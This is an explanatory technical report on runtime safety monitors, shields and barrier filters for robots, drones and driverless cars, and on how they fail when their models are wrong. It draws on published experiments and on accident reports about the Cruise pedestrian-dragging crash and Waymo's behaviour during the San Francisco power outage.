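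A monitor that compares only two readings at a time misses slow drift. In one example, another aircraft flies at a constant speed of 0.5 and the sensor is accurate to within ±0.1. Two successive readings may then differ by 0.2 without an alarm, so readings of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 would raise none. Over ten steps, the undetected error could reach 2.2, more than four times the aircraft's speed.

Mitsch and Platzer remedy this by tracking the range of true values that fit all the readings so far. The reading of 0.5 allows true speeds from 0.4 to 0.6. The reading of 0.6 narrows this to between 0.5 and 0.6, and the reading of 0.7 leaves only 0.6. After the reading of 0.8, no constant speed fits all four readings, so the monitor raises an alarm.

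In simulations with random disturbances, the monitors classified every step correctly with perfect sensors. With noisy sensors, 94% of the steps that a water tank's monitor passed fit the model, and the monitor passed 93% of all the steps that fit the model.

All of this assumes that a sensor's error never exceeds its stated limit. Mitsch and Platzer leave it to other software to detect faulty sensors. The glass door breaks the assumption because the delivery robot's laser passes through it and measures the distance to the wall behind. As the robot approaches, that distance shrinks at exactly the rate the model predicts, so the model monitor accepts every step up to the collision.

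### Off-model learning: keeping several models

A monitor for a single model can reject that model but has no other model to use. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) instead gives the machine a set of candidate models, each with its own safety proof and pair of monitors. The machine may take only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate. After each action, it discards the candidates whose predictions did not match what happened. As the set shrinks, more actions become available.

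The candidate models come from systematic changes to an initial model, and each change also updates the safety proof. For example, one change adds a disturbance to the equations, and another lets a stationary obstacle move in a circle. Another method learns linear equations from recorded data and derives a matching controller and proof.

Suppose the delivery robot has three candidate models, in which the surface allows braking at 5, 2.5 and 1 metres per second squared. At first the robot has to allow for the third, so at 10 metres per second it must start braking 52 metres before any obstacle. It can shorten this distance by briefly touching the brakes on an empty stretch of path. If its speed falls by half a metre per second in a tenth of a second, it can discard the two slippery candidates. Fulton and Platzer build such experiments into their algorithm. They prove that it eventually discards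 the wrong candidates with probability one if every state has an action that is safe under all candidates and would expose the wrong ones.

The main experiment was a simulated cruise control that keeps a car from hitting the one ahead. An unknown factor, which changed only between episodes, multiplied the car's acceleration. Over 1,000 training episodes of up to 100 steps, the algorithm had no crashes, while an earlier method that used one model had 204. The algorithm also earned more reward. In a second simulation, a car had to cross an intersection and then avoid a pedestrian who might or might not step onto a crossing. The algorithm restored the full set of candidates when the car moved from the first task to the second.

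These results support the theorem when its main assumption holds, namely that one of the candidate models is accurate. Fulton and Platzer say their experiments start from a set that "contains the one true model". Neither simulation covers the case where the set lacks the true model.

A wrong candidate model may remain because nothing the machine has done so far contradicts it. The machine then treats that model's safe actions as safe, although no proof covers them. Alternatively, the data may rule out every candidate. The published algorithm permits any action that is safe under all the remaining models, and when none remain, every action meets that condition. Followed literally, the algorithm would drop all restrictions when the evidence of danger was strongest. The shield with the "paradise state" has the same flaw. The remedy for both is a default response that no proof covers.

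The set can also become wrong during a journey. If the robot tests its brakes on dry asphalt, discards the candidate models for slippery roads and later reaches ice, it will have already discarded the correct model. The cruise control experiment avoided this problem by holding the unknown factor constant within each episode. Restoring the discarded models from time to time would help, but the robot would have to become cautious again each time.

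### Deviations that appear only after the danger has begun

Measurements can refute a model only if its predictions differ from what happens. While the delivery robot drives at a steady speed, the models for dry asphalt, wet leaves and ice all predict the same motion, because grip has almost no effect until the robot brakes or turns. Mitsch and Platzer make the same point about cars, where a controller has to act first and then use the change in speed to estimate how far the real acceleration differs from the one it chose.

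In the earlier braking example, the monitor triggers the brake 12 metres from an obstacle, and the robot has 10 metres left when its wheels begin to slow. Suppose a model monitor checks the speed a tenth of a second later. The model predicts 9.5 metres per second, but the measured speed is 9.75, so the monitor correctly detects that the surface is too slippery. By then the robot has 9 metres left and needs 19 to stop. It already could not stop in time when the monitor received its first evidence, so the alarm cannot prevent the collision.

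A brake test would have helped if it came early enough. If the robot had begun braking 25 metres from the obstacle, it would have had about 22 metres left when the alarm came, and it could have stopped in 19 by continuing to brake. But a test covers only the surface under the wheels during the test, and the leaves might start beyond that stretch. Frequent tests would also make the ride slow and uncomfortable, which matters more if the robot carries passengers.

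A monitor can detect a fault early when the fault develops gradually and shows in normal operation. Brakes that wear down over several months, for example, affect every routine stop. The monitor gets no early evidence of a fault that appears only in emergencies or does its damage between two samples.

### Situations that look the same to the sensors

Better algorithms cannot help when the sensors do not carry the necessary information. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit that applies to every monitor. Consider two situations and an action that is safe in one but dangerous in the other. Their result is

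*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1

Here *α* is the monitor's risk of permitting a dangerous action in the second situation, and *β* is its probability of refusing the safe action in the first. *δ* measures how well the monitor's information separates the two situations. It is the largest difference between the probability of any set of readings in one situation and the probability of the same set in the other, so it is 0 if the situations look identical to the monitor and 1 if the monitor can always tell them apart.

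Suppose a robot's laser gives identical readings in an open corridor and in one blocked by a closed glass door. A monitor that lets the robot drive through 99% of open corridors must also let it drive at 99% of glass doors, because it receives the same information in both cases. If faint reflections from the glass raise *δ*, the total variation distance between the two distributions of readings, to 0.3, the monitor would still let the robot drive at the door at least 69% of the time. Stopping in only 1% of open corridors and driving at only 1% of glass doors requires a *δ* of at least 0.98. More measurements help only if some available action or sensor would produce different readings in the two situations.

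Wan and colleagues do not conclude that machines with limited sensors are always unsafe. They describe three ways to avoid the problem:

- The designer can rule out the dangerous situation in advance, for example by checking that the building has no glass doors.
- The monitor can permit only actions that are safe in both situations, such as moving so slowly that a collision does no harm.
- If no proposed action is safe in both, the monitor can hand over to a fallback that engineers have certified separately.

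The third option works only if the fallback is safe in both situations. Suppose the robot must stop in one situation because a person is in front of it, and must keep moving in the other because it is on a tram line. If both produce the same readings, neither stopping nor moving is safe in both situations. All three options also require the designer to know that the dangerous situation exists. If the failure mode is unmodelled, the designer considers only the harmless situation and sees no ambiguity to resolve.

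Partial information creates a further risk if the primary controller can try again after a rejection. Wan and colleagues consider a monitor that tests each proposed action separately and accepts a dangerous one 5% of the time. If the errors are independent and every proposal is dangerous, the controller has a 40% chance of getting at least one accepted in ten proposals and a 92% chance in 50. They recommend that the monitor first work out the whole set of permitted actions from its estimate of the state, so that repeated attempts cannot exploit separate errors.

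### Events that never appeared in the data

A designer who does not trust a model can try to learn one from data, but a finite amount of data cannot show that something never happens. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build shields from samples of how often each action leads from one state to another. They use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard way to calculate which probabilities are compatible with an observed count. For an event that never occurred in *N* samples, the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval is

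1 − 0.025^(1/*N*)

With 20,000 samples, this limit is about 1.8 in 10,000. A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If it were in the same state and took the same action each time, an event that never occurred in 20,000 trials could still happen up to 6.6 times an hour. Ten times as much data lowers the limit by a factor of ten, but no finite amount of data brings it to zero.

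Small probabilities matter in shielding because a shield has to account for the worst case over a long time. Suppose a crash might follow any action with a probability of 1.8 in 10,000. The worst-case chance of getting through an hour without a crash is then about 0.1%. No choice of actions would meet a reasonable safety target, so the shield could not approve any action.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore need information that the samples do not contain. In one version of their method, which they also test in simulation, they assume that the designer knows the transition graph, the list of which states can follow which. The shield ignores every transition not on the list and uses the data only to estimate the probabilities of the rest. In the other version, they assume that every transition that can occur has at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 1 in 100 and all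 20,000 samples led to the same next state, the shield can exclude any other transition with high confidence, because one that met the minimum would almost certainly have appeared in the samples.

Both assumptions rule out events that the data cannot rule out. An event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would probably not appear in 20,000 samples, and assuming a minimum probability of 1 in 100 would then remove it from the model. The designer could assume a minimum of 1 in 100,000 instead, but would need about 370,000 samples for each action in each state. Even then, samples collected with solid parcels would not bound how often the water in a half-full drum surges forward.

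### Alarms without a safe response

An alarm from a model monitor shows that the model is wrong but usually not how. Whether the alarm prevents an accident depends on the fallback. The most useful fallbacks stay safe under many models, including ones nobody has written down. For example, a delivery robot moving at 2 metres per second can stop within 2.4 metres even on ice, including its 0.2-second delay. It can therefore respond to almost any unexplained change in grip by slowing to that speed, provided it has enough distance left to slow down.

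Even stopping relies on assumptions about the surroundings. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, distinguish a robot that never collides while moving, but might still stop on a tram line, from one that also leaves others enough room to avoid it. To prove the stronger property, they had to assume a minimum braking ability and a maximum reaction time for the other vehicle. An alarm about the robot's own brakes would not cast doubt on those assumptions, but an alarm about how the other vehicle moves might.

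An aircraft in flight cannot stop to stay safe. If the monitor's model of the wings or engines is wrong, any fallback still has to fly the aircraft, and the engineers probably designed that fallback with the same model. The monitor can warn the pilots or switch to a controller based on different assumptions. Either response may work, but the original proof is not evidence that it will.

An alarm that comes too late for one machine can still protect others. After the first robot slides on wet leaves, its operator can order the rest of the fleet to slow down, and engineers can add the new braking rate to the model. This helps only if the harm from the first accident is tolerable and someone identifies the cause before the next robot reaches the leaves.

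## Experiments that deliberately make the model wrong

A monitor cannot always detect that its model is wrong. To measure how much harm an undetected error does, researchers can build a monitor from one model and test it on a plant that behaves differently. In the experiments below, monitors without a margin often failed even when the errors were modest. Margins prevented most of those failures but usually reduced performance considerably.

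### Shields with the wrong probabilities

A shield built from a small sample almost certainly contains wrong probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues measured the effect of these errors in three simulated tasks, with two versions of each: media streaming, a grid with coloured bombs, and Pacman. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. They used these samples to build one shield with the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, and robust shields based on the worst probabilities within a confidence interval. For comparison, they built a shield from the true probabilities.

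The shields based on frequencies often missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes, although the programs they protected often earned high rewards. The robust shields met the required level wherever the researchers could build them. In a slippery version of Pacman, small samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet that level. As the samples grew, the rewards under the robust shields approached those under the shield with the true probabilities.

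Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, and the researchers repeated each experiment with three random seeds. Even if all 45 episodes had no violations, the failure rate could still be about 6%. The results are therefore better evidence that the robust shields improve safety than of how often they fail. The experiments also tested only the effect of sampling error, because the tasks did not change between sampling and testing.

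In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) trained a program to find a route through a grid of at most 49 cells, then added obstacles that had not been there during training. Without a shield, the program followed its old route and collided. A shield that replaced every unsafe move with a stop prevented the collision but left the program stuck. The predictive shield simulated safe moves before choosing one. With a lookahead of one step, it found routes around the obstacles that were on average about 6% longer than the shortest route.

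Jin and colleagues describe their method as robust to shifts such as the one between simulation and reality, but they tested it only in these grids. More importantly, only the learning program's model was out of date. They assumed that the shield had a safe fallback and a correct safety model that included the new obstacles. The experiment therefore shows that a correct shield can help a program with an outdated model, but not what happens when the shield's model is outdated too.

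They also explain why unpredictable obstacles would be harder. An obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of their largest grid. A shield with a hard guarantee would have to avoid all 25 cells.

### Barrier filters with the wrong physical constants

*Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (Autenrieb, Fisher and Annaswamy, 2026) simulates a four-rotor drone that has to fly around a sphere. It introduces fixed errors in the equations for the drone's motion and in how strongly the drone responds to commands. Two barrier filters without a margin let the drone hit the sphere. Two existing adaptive filters, which adjust to the errors during flight, avoided it but produced more oscillation. The paper's own filter avoided the sphere with a smoother path.

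Their design uses a reference model, an idealised drone whose equations the designer knows exactly. An adaptive controller adjusts itself to make the real drone follow this reference, and the filter checks commands on the reference. It adds a margin for the gap *e* between the two:

*ḣ*(*x*ₘ) ≥ −*γh*(*x*ₘ) + *γL*₁‖*e*‖ + *L*₂‖*ė*‖

Here *x*ₘ is the state of the reference model and *γ* is a positive constant. *L*₁ and *L*₂ limit how much the barrier value and its rate of change can differ for a given gap. As the real drone follows the reference more closely, ‖*e*‖ shrinks and the filter allows more freedom. The filter can't calculate *ė* exactly, so it uses an upper bound based on the largest parameter errors the designer considers possible. That part of the margin remains even when the drone follows the reference perfectly.

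This comparison suggests that ignoring parameter errors can cause a crash, but it doesn't show how large the errors have to be. Autenrieb and colleagues don't report the size of the errors or the number of runs.

Silano (2026), in *Readiness Barrier Functions*, provides both for drones with more rotors than they need. These drones can produce the same lift with many combinations of rotor speeds, but some combinations make them sluggish, because a rotor that has almost stopped or is spinning near its limit can hardly change its thrust. Silano's filter therefore keeps the drone's control authority, the range of changes in force and torque that the rotors can quickly deliver, above a minimum. A drone below that minimum has not crashed, but it is less able to respond.

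Silano gave each simulated drone random errors in motor torque and rotor drag and tested 50 drones at each level of error. The table shows how many fell below the floor.

| Largest parameter error | No filter | Filter without a margin | Robust filter | Robust floor as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 46% | 0% | 44% |
| 20% | 64% | 52% | 0% | 18% |
| 30% | 64% | 54% | 0% | 7% |

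The last column explains much of the robust filter's success. To guarantee a floor despite errors of 30%, Silano had to lower it to 7% of the original. Based on the published margins at that error level, the worst drone kept about 37% of the authority required by the original floor under the robust filter, 46% under the filter without a margin, and 36% with no filter. In this test, the robust filter did not leave the drones with more authority, and its guarantee held because the floor was lower.

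A stricter test with a slightly higher floor shows that the details of the robust filter matter. Silano compared it with a version that allowed for parameter errors when calculating the current authority but not when predicting how drag would change the rotor speeds. With errors of 30%, that version failed on 48% of the drones, and the full robust filter failed on none.

### Mechanisms missing from the model

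Changing a constant does not change the form of the equations. Silano also tested the filter, with its simple model unchanged, on a much more detailed simulated drone built from wind-tunnel measurements of a propeller and the specifications of a real motor. The simulation included turbulence, a battery that lost voltage under load, and delayed, noisy measurements of rotor speed.

The filter coped well with sharp rolls and with an external load that twisted the drone back and forth. Without a robust margin, it kept the drone's authority above the required floor in all 45 of these runs. At an airspeed of 15 metres per second, however, the air flowing through the rotors changed their thrust and drag by more than the model allowed for, and the drone's authority fell below the floor with every method that Silano tested at that speed. The filter still did best. At its lowest, the drone had about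 96% of the required authority, compared with about 70% for the other methods.

The robust version failed in a different way. It held back 15% of the motor torque in case the motor constants were wrong, which left too little for a 1.8-kilogram drone to resist a strong twisting load. The drone lost control of its orientation in four of five runs. The resulting airflow pushed its true authority below the floor, but the authority that the filter calculated never fell below it, so the filter gave no warning.

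*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tests Simplex on a wheeled robot meant for delivering parcels. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of a planned path, as it would have to on a pavement. Every 0.05 seconds, the monitor predicted whether the fallback could still recover at the next check. The researchers repeatedly made the primary controller faulty by reversing its turning commands, so that it steered away from the path.

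The proof held as long as the simulated robot obeyed the monitor's equations, which assume that the robot reaches any commanded speed and turning rate instantly and that its wheels do not slip. In 4,000 such runs, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. In a more realistic simulator with wheel slip and noisy sensors, the same monitor let the robot stray up to 3.3 metres. The physical robot strayed up to 11.4 metres.

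The researchers then made the monitor predict further ahead. It assumed the faulty command would continue for longer, so it switched to the fallback earlier. The table gives the largest deviation on circular paths.

| Prediction time (s) | Realistic simulator (m) | Physical robot (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.3 | 11.4 |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The longer prediction still leaves out wheel slip and motor delay. It works as a margin because it gives the fallback more room, whatever causes the error. A monitor can therefore still work when its model omits a mechanism, as long as the effects are small enough for the extra room to absorb.

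The researchers had to find the right margin by experiment. In simulation, 0.5 seconds seemed to be enough, but the physical robot broke the limit at that setting in tests where the monitor could switch between two fallback controllers, a faster one and a slower one that could recover from more states. Only 0.75 seconds kept the physical robot within the limit in every test on circular paths.

Jäger and colleagues also let a neural network drive the robot along an urban test track, with a prediction time of 0.6 seconds. In three runs the robot strayed at most 0.41 metres, and the fallback intervened about once per run. They suggest adding wheel slip, motor delays and limits on acceleration to the model, so that a proof could replace the tuned prediction time. That would correct these known omissions but not any others.

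### Margins that change with the data

A fixed margin has to cover the worst conditions even if they rarely occur. Several methods instead adjust the margin as data come in.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) built a shield that learns its probabilities while the program it protects learns its task. They assumed that the possible transitions between states were known in advance. They tested the shield in five simulated environments and repeated each configuration 100 times.

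Pessimism about unknown probabilities did not always make the program safer. In a task where an aircraft had to avoid another, the program found an imperfect route early on. Repeated flights made the shield's risk estimates for that route more precise, while its estimates elsewhere remained uncertain. A pessimistic shield therefore rated the familiar route as safer and kept the program on it, even though a safer one might have existed. The final programs had an accident in about 8% of episodes, although the shield's target was a risk of at most 5% over the next 100 steps. When no action met that target, the shield allowed the actions closest in risk to the safest available.

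The shield could also fail by not looking far enough ahead. In one environment, the program had to choose between two roads, each 100 steps long, and the more rewarding one was dangerous. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the final programs had an accident in 40.1% of episodes. With 100 steps or more, they had none. In another environment, where the program had to collect rewards near a gravity well, increasing the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps cut the accident rate from 47.1% to 1.5%, but also cut the average reward from 24.6 to 1.2. More accurate probabilities would not have prevented the accidents caused by short lookaheads, because the shield stopped calculating before it reached the danger.

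*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) uses statistics to reduce the margin of a barrier filter during operation. At each step, the filter predicts the next barrier value, then measures how far the real value falls short of the prediction. If a smaller margin would have covered the shortfall at almost every step, the filter can switch to it.

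The method keeps a score for each candidate margin. In an example from the paper, the score starts at 1 and the test asks whether the shortfall exceeds the candidate margin with a probability of at least 10% per step:

- After a step in which the margin would have been enough, the filter multiplies the score by 1.05.
- After a step in which it would have been too small, the filter multiplies the score by 0.55.
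- When the score reaches 20, the filter accepts the margin.

If the risk were 10% or more at every step, the score would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the filter checked it. The method therefore suits continuous monitoring. Accepting a margin takes at least 62 steps, or about six seconds at ten steps a second, and each shortfall larger than the margin adds about 12 steps.

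Much smaller risks take much longer to rule out. For a risk of one in a million per step, even the fastest version of the test would need about three million steps without an excess.

The method also depends on two assumptions that data from normal operation cannot confirm. The designer must supply a starting margin that is large enough in all conditions, and must assume a limit on how much the risk can rise after the test, because the score describes only past steps. If the designer allows for a sudden increase, such as a patch of ice after a week of dry paths, the filter can use much less of the freedom it has gained.

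### Small violations and physical buffers

Some of the violations in these experiments would not have caused an accident. At a prediction time of 0.5 seconds, Jäger's robot exceeded its 1-metre limit by 4 centimetres in one test and 11 centimetres in another. Neither violation would do any harm if the pavement were clear for another 20 centimetres.

Barrier filters for drones often include a similar buffer. Harms, Jacquet and Alexis (2025), in *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions*, treat each point that a laser scanner detects as the centre of a forbidden sphere. For an obstacle at distance *d* and a sphere of radius *ε*, their filter starts from the quantity

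*d*² − *ε*²

Suppose *ε* is 0.5 metres and the drone extends 0.3 metres from its centre. At a distance of 0.45 metres, the quantity is about −0.05, so the drone has violated the constraint, although it is still 15 centimetres from the obstacle. The complete barrier function also accounts for the drone's motion, so it can turn negative before the drone enters the sphere.

A barrier filter is also designed to correct a violation. Its condition is *ḣ* ≥ −*α*(*h*), and in the usual extended form *α*(*h*) is negative when *h* is negative. The filter must then choose a command that makes *h* rise, which moves the plant back towards the safe set. If the real plant responds roughly as the model predicts, a small error produces a small excursion that doesn't keep growing.

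Small violations with no collision therefore count in favour of filters. The plant has left the safe set, so the formal guarantee has failed, but the filter and the buffer together have still prevented harm. A filter can also work with delays longer than its proof covers. The proof covered delays of up to 0.63 milliseconds, but in Silano's detailed simulation the filter kept the drone above the floor with delays of 20 milliseconds. It first failed at 40 milliseconds, in one of three runs.

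Flights with real hardware add some support. Harms and colleagues flew a quadrotor among obstacles indoors and outdoors, sometimes with a primary controller meant to crash it, and report that their filter kept it safe. Their model omits air resistance and the motors' upper limits, so it cannot have matched the drone exactly. But the flights don't isolate the effect of any one modeling error.

A buffer helps only if the designer chooses it before the test and it is much larger than the error. With the shortest prediction time, Jäger's robot strayed more than 10 metres beyond its limit, and a buffer large enough to cover that would not fit on any pavement.

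### Which errors the experiments introduced

The next table sorts the controlled experiments by the five places where a model can be wrong. It leaves out the grid experiments by Jin and colleagues, because their shield had a correct model.

| Place | Error in the experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter values | Wrong probabilities (Hamel-De le Court and colleagues; Brorholt and colleagues), flight constants (Autenrieb and colleagues) or motor constants (Silano) | Monitors without a margin often failed; robust versions usually met their targets, sometimes because the targets were lower |
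| Size of disturbances | Turbulence and external loads (Silano) | The ordinary filter kept its floor, but the robust version lost control under a heavy load |
| Structure | Airflow at high speed (Silano); wheel slip and slow motors (Jäger and colleagues) | At the highest airspeed every method failed; a longer prediction time protected the wheeled robot |
| Sensed state | Delayed measurements (Silano); noisy and infrequent position readings (Jäger and colleagues) | The drone tolerated short delays; the robot tests did not separate sensing errors from wheel slip |
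| Effect of the fallback | Recovery that differed from the proof (Jäger and colleagues) | Some violations occurred when the robot switched between fallbacks |

Three of these five studies changed only parameter values. The flight-envelope experiments mentioned earlier used parameter errors and external disturbances. Only two studies, one by Silano and one by Jäger and colleagues, tested monitors whose equations lacked a mechanism that affected the plant. Six studies are too few to describe the whole field, but most of their evidence concerns the errors that are easiest to introduce.

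Even the mechanisms missing from the models were familiar to engineers, such as wheel slip and airflow through rotors, and simulators already include them. If nobody designing a delivery robot thinks of the water in a half-full drum, the simulation will omit it too. Hardware tests can reveal such omissions by chance, but only in the conditions the experimenters choose.

None of the studies tested a fallback that worked as intended and still caused harm, such as a robot that stops on a tram line. The experiments also cannot provide failure rates for ordinary use, because the researchers decided how often each error occurred. For example, Silano's unprotected filter failed on 54% of the drones, but every drone had been given errors of up to 30%, and the experiment did not measure how many real drones have errors that large.

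A blind test would be more informative about unmodelled failure modes. One team would build the monitor, and another would add a mechanism to the plant without telling the first. None of these studies used that design. It would still test only mechanisms the second team had thought of.

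## Accident reports: driverless cars

Accidents on public roads can involve errors that no experimenter thought to introduce, and driverless cars record these accidents in detail. A good report can therefore establish what happened in one accident, in what order and by what mechanism, but not how often monitors fail, because nobody investigates a crash that a monitor prevented. The companies that operate the cars also write or commission many of the reports.

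These companies' cars have software that detects trouble during a drive and responds with a fixed fallback, such as stopping, pulling over or asking a person for help. The companies do not describe these monitors in the mathematical terms of Simplex or barrier functions.

### The Cruise accident in San Francisco

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a company that General Motors mostly owned. It ran over her, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what the company had told regulators. Cruise (2024) released both reports, with many details in Exponent's report blacked out.

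The table follows Exponent's timeline, which counts from the moment the taxi first touched the pedestrian.

| Time (s) | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph. The taxi is in the next lane at 17.6 mph. |
| −1.17 | The pedestrian separates from the Nissan. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane. |
| −0.3 | The taxi's software classifies her correctly for the last time. |
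| −0.25 | The software starts to brake and steer right. |
| 0 | The taxi's front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops. |
| 1.83 | The taxi moves off again to pull over, and later reaches 7.7 mph. |
| 3.8 | The traction control reacts because her body is resisting the taxi's motion. |
| 5.8 | A check on the wheel speeds detects a fault and triggers an immediate stop. |
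| 8.8 | The taxi comes to its final stop. |

Until the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the taxi's software tracked both accurately, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either would enter the taxi's own path. The error was in the structure of the model, which did not account for a collision between them or for where the pedestrian might land afterward.

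Exponent concluded that the taxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the first collision, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Its figures leave some doubt about the first conclusion, because the taxi could have stopped in time if the software had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, about 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit her. Exponent allows human drivers two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, but software can react much faster. An independent analysis, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), holds that the taxi had several possible ways to avoid the first impact.

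### Why pulling over caused further harm

After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response based on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The most cautious response was to make an emergency stop and stay in place. After less severe collisions, the car pulled over to the outermost lane, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash.

The software worked out where the impact had been from the positions of the objects it had tracked just before. The pedestrian was lying on the road, where the taxi's laser sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the taxi and recorded a side collision. Pulling over would have been reasonable if she had been beside the taxi.

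A second error contributed. The taxi had already stopped in the outermost lane, so it did not need to move. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not accept the position as a place to stop.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. The fallback responded as designed for a side collision, but the sensed state and the map were wrong. It was also a common-cause failure. The collision detector used the same tracking that had lost the pedestrian before the impact, so it had no independent way to find her.

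Unlike the glass door in the earlier example, the woman was partly visible to the taxi's sensors. A camera on the left side captured her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

A simpler monitor eventually stopped the taxi. As the taxi dragged the woman, its left rear wheel turned at a different speed from the other three, and a malfunction check treated the difference as a fault. This check had no representation of a person under the car, but it did not depend on the object tracking. It responded about four seconds after the taxi had moved off.

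The accident was only partly due to an unmodelled failure mode. Cruise's designers had foreseen that a car might hit a pedestrian and had programmed an emergency stop for a frontal impact. They had not adequately provided for a person lying so low that the collision detector would misjudge her position. Staying still would have been safer than pulling over. Exponent also notes that an attentive human driver would have felt an impact and investigated before driving on.

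Exponent relied on data from Cruise, its client. Stanford CIS (2024), a law and technology centre, pointed out that the published analysis is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Still, the finding that the taxi drove on because its software misjudged the collision was hardly in Cruise's interest. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise staff did not mention the dragging when they briefed regulators the next day. They relied instead on a video, but connection problems probably obscured it in three of the meetings. If the injury had been less serious, the public might never have learned how the fallback failed.

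### What Cruise's recall changed

Cruise recalled the collision detection software on all 950 of its driverless systems. It estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles by the time of the accident. The chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is about 39% if the rate is one per 10 million miles, and about 5% if it is one per 100 million. A single accident is not enough evidence to determine which rate is more accurate.

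According to Cruise, a car with the updated software "would have remained stationary" on 2 October. Cruise says the defect could appear after a collision with a pedestrian who is low on the ground in the car's path. This description covers more than the one accident, and Cruise simulated comparable circumstances. But it did not explain how the update recognises such a collision, or whether the car would also stay still if someone ended up underneath it in another way.

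Driving on public roads has provided little evidence about the update. NHTSA, the US car safety regulator, closed its investigation in January 2025, and its *ODI Resume* (2025) notes that Cruise had ceased operations by then.

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* proposes a more general rule that a car that has hit a pedestrian should not move until a person confirms remotely that it may. This would have prevented the dragging however the software classified the impact. Confirmation might also have been quick, because Cruise's remote assistance staff seem to have known of the dragging almost immediately, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). But the rule works only if a person is available to answer.

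### Waymo and the San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had prepared its cars to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. If the software's confidence in a choice is low, the car can send a remote worker a request to confirm it.

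Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with unlit traffic lights on the day of the San Francisco power outage. But so many cars sent confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. In *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, Mijares Torres (2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

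The model included dark signals, but Waymo had not planned well enough for how many cars would need help at the same time. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment and that they had worked during smaller outages.

A queue can fail suddenly when demand exceeds its capacity. Suppose 20 remote workers can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 a minute between them. If 30 requests arrive each minute, most cars get an answer quickly. If 50 arrive, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one takes seven and a half minutes to reach the front. A fallback can therefore pass many small tests and still fail in a large outage. These numbers are only an illustration, as Waymo did not publish the actual delays.

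When one car stops to wait at a junction, it is being cautious and delays only a few other drivers. When dozens of cars do this on crowded streets, they can cause a jam. Stanford CIS observed that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, and that a system that treats each car as independent may struggle to clear such a jam, because some cars have to move before others can.

Bloomfield and Rushby trace many system failures to designers drawing the system's boundary too narrowly, considering the machine and its immediate surroundings but overlooking the wider context. They give a halted train as an example of a safe failure. It is safe partly because railway signals keep other trains off its section of track. A stopped taxi has no such protection and may block an ambulance.

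As a second fallback, Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in groups, partly to avoid obstructing emergency vehicles. Here, unlike in the Cruise accident, pulling over was safer than staying still.

The company then updated its whole fleet to receive information about regional power cuts, so that the cars can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce the number of requests in the next outage, partly by making the cars less cautious. It does not help if hundreds of cars request help for another reason, such as an earthquake or thick smoke, or if they cannot reach anyone because the mobile network has failed. A fix for the whole class of failures would limit how many cars can wait in traffic at once, for example by withdrawing part of the fleet whenever the queue of requests grows too long. Waymo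 also promised to improve its emergency procedures, which could help in a wider range of events, but it gave few details.

### Waymo in freeway construction zones

In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into parts of freeways that were closed for construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the first incidents. In six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes closed for construction.

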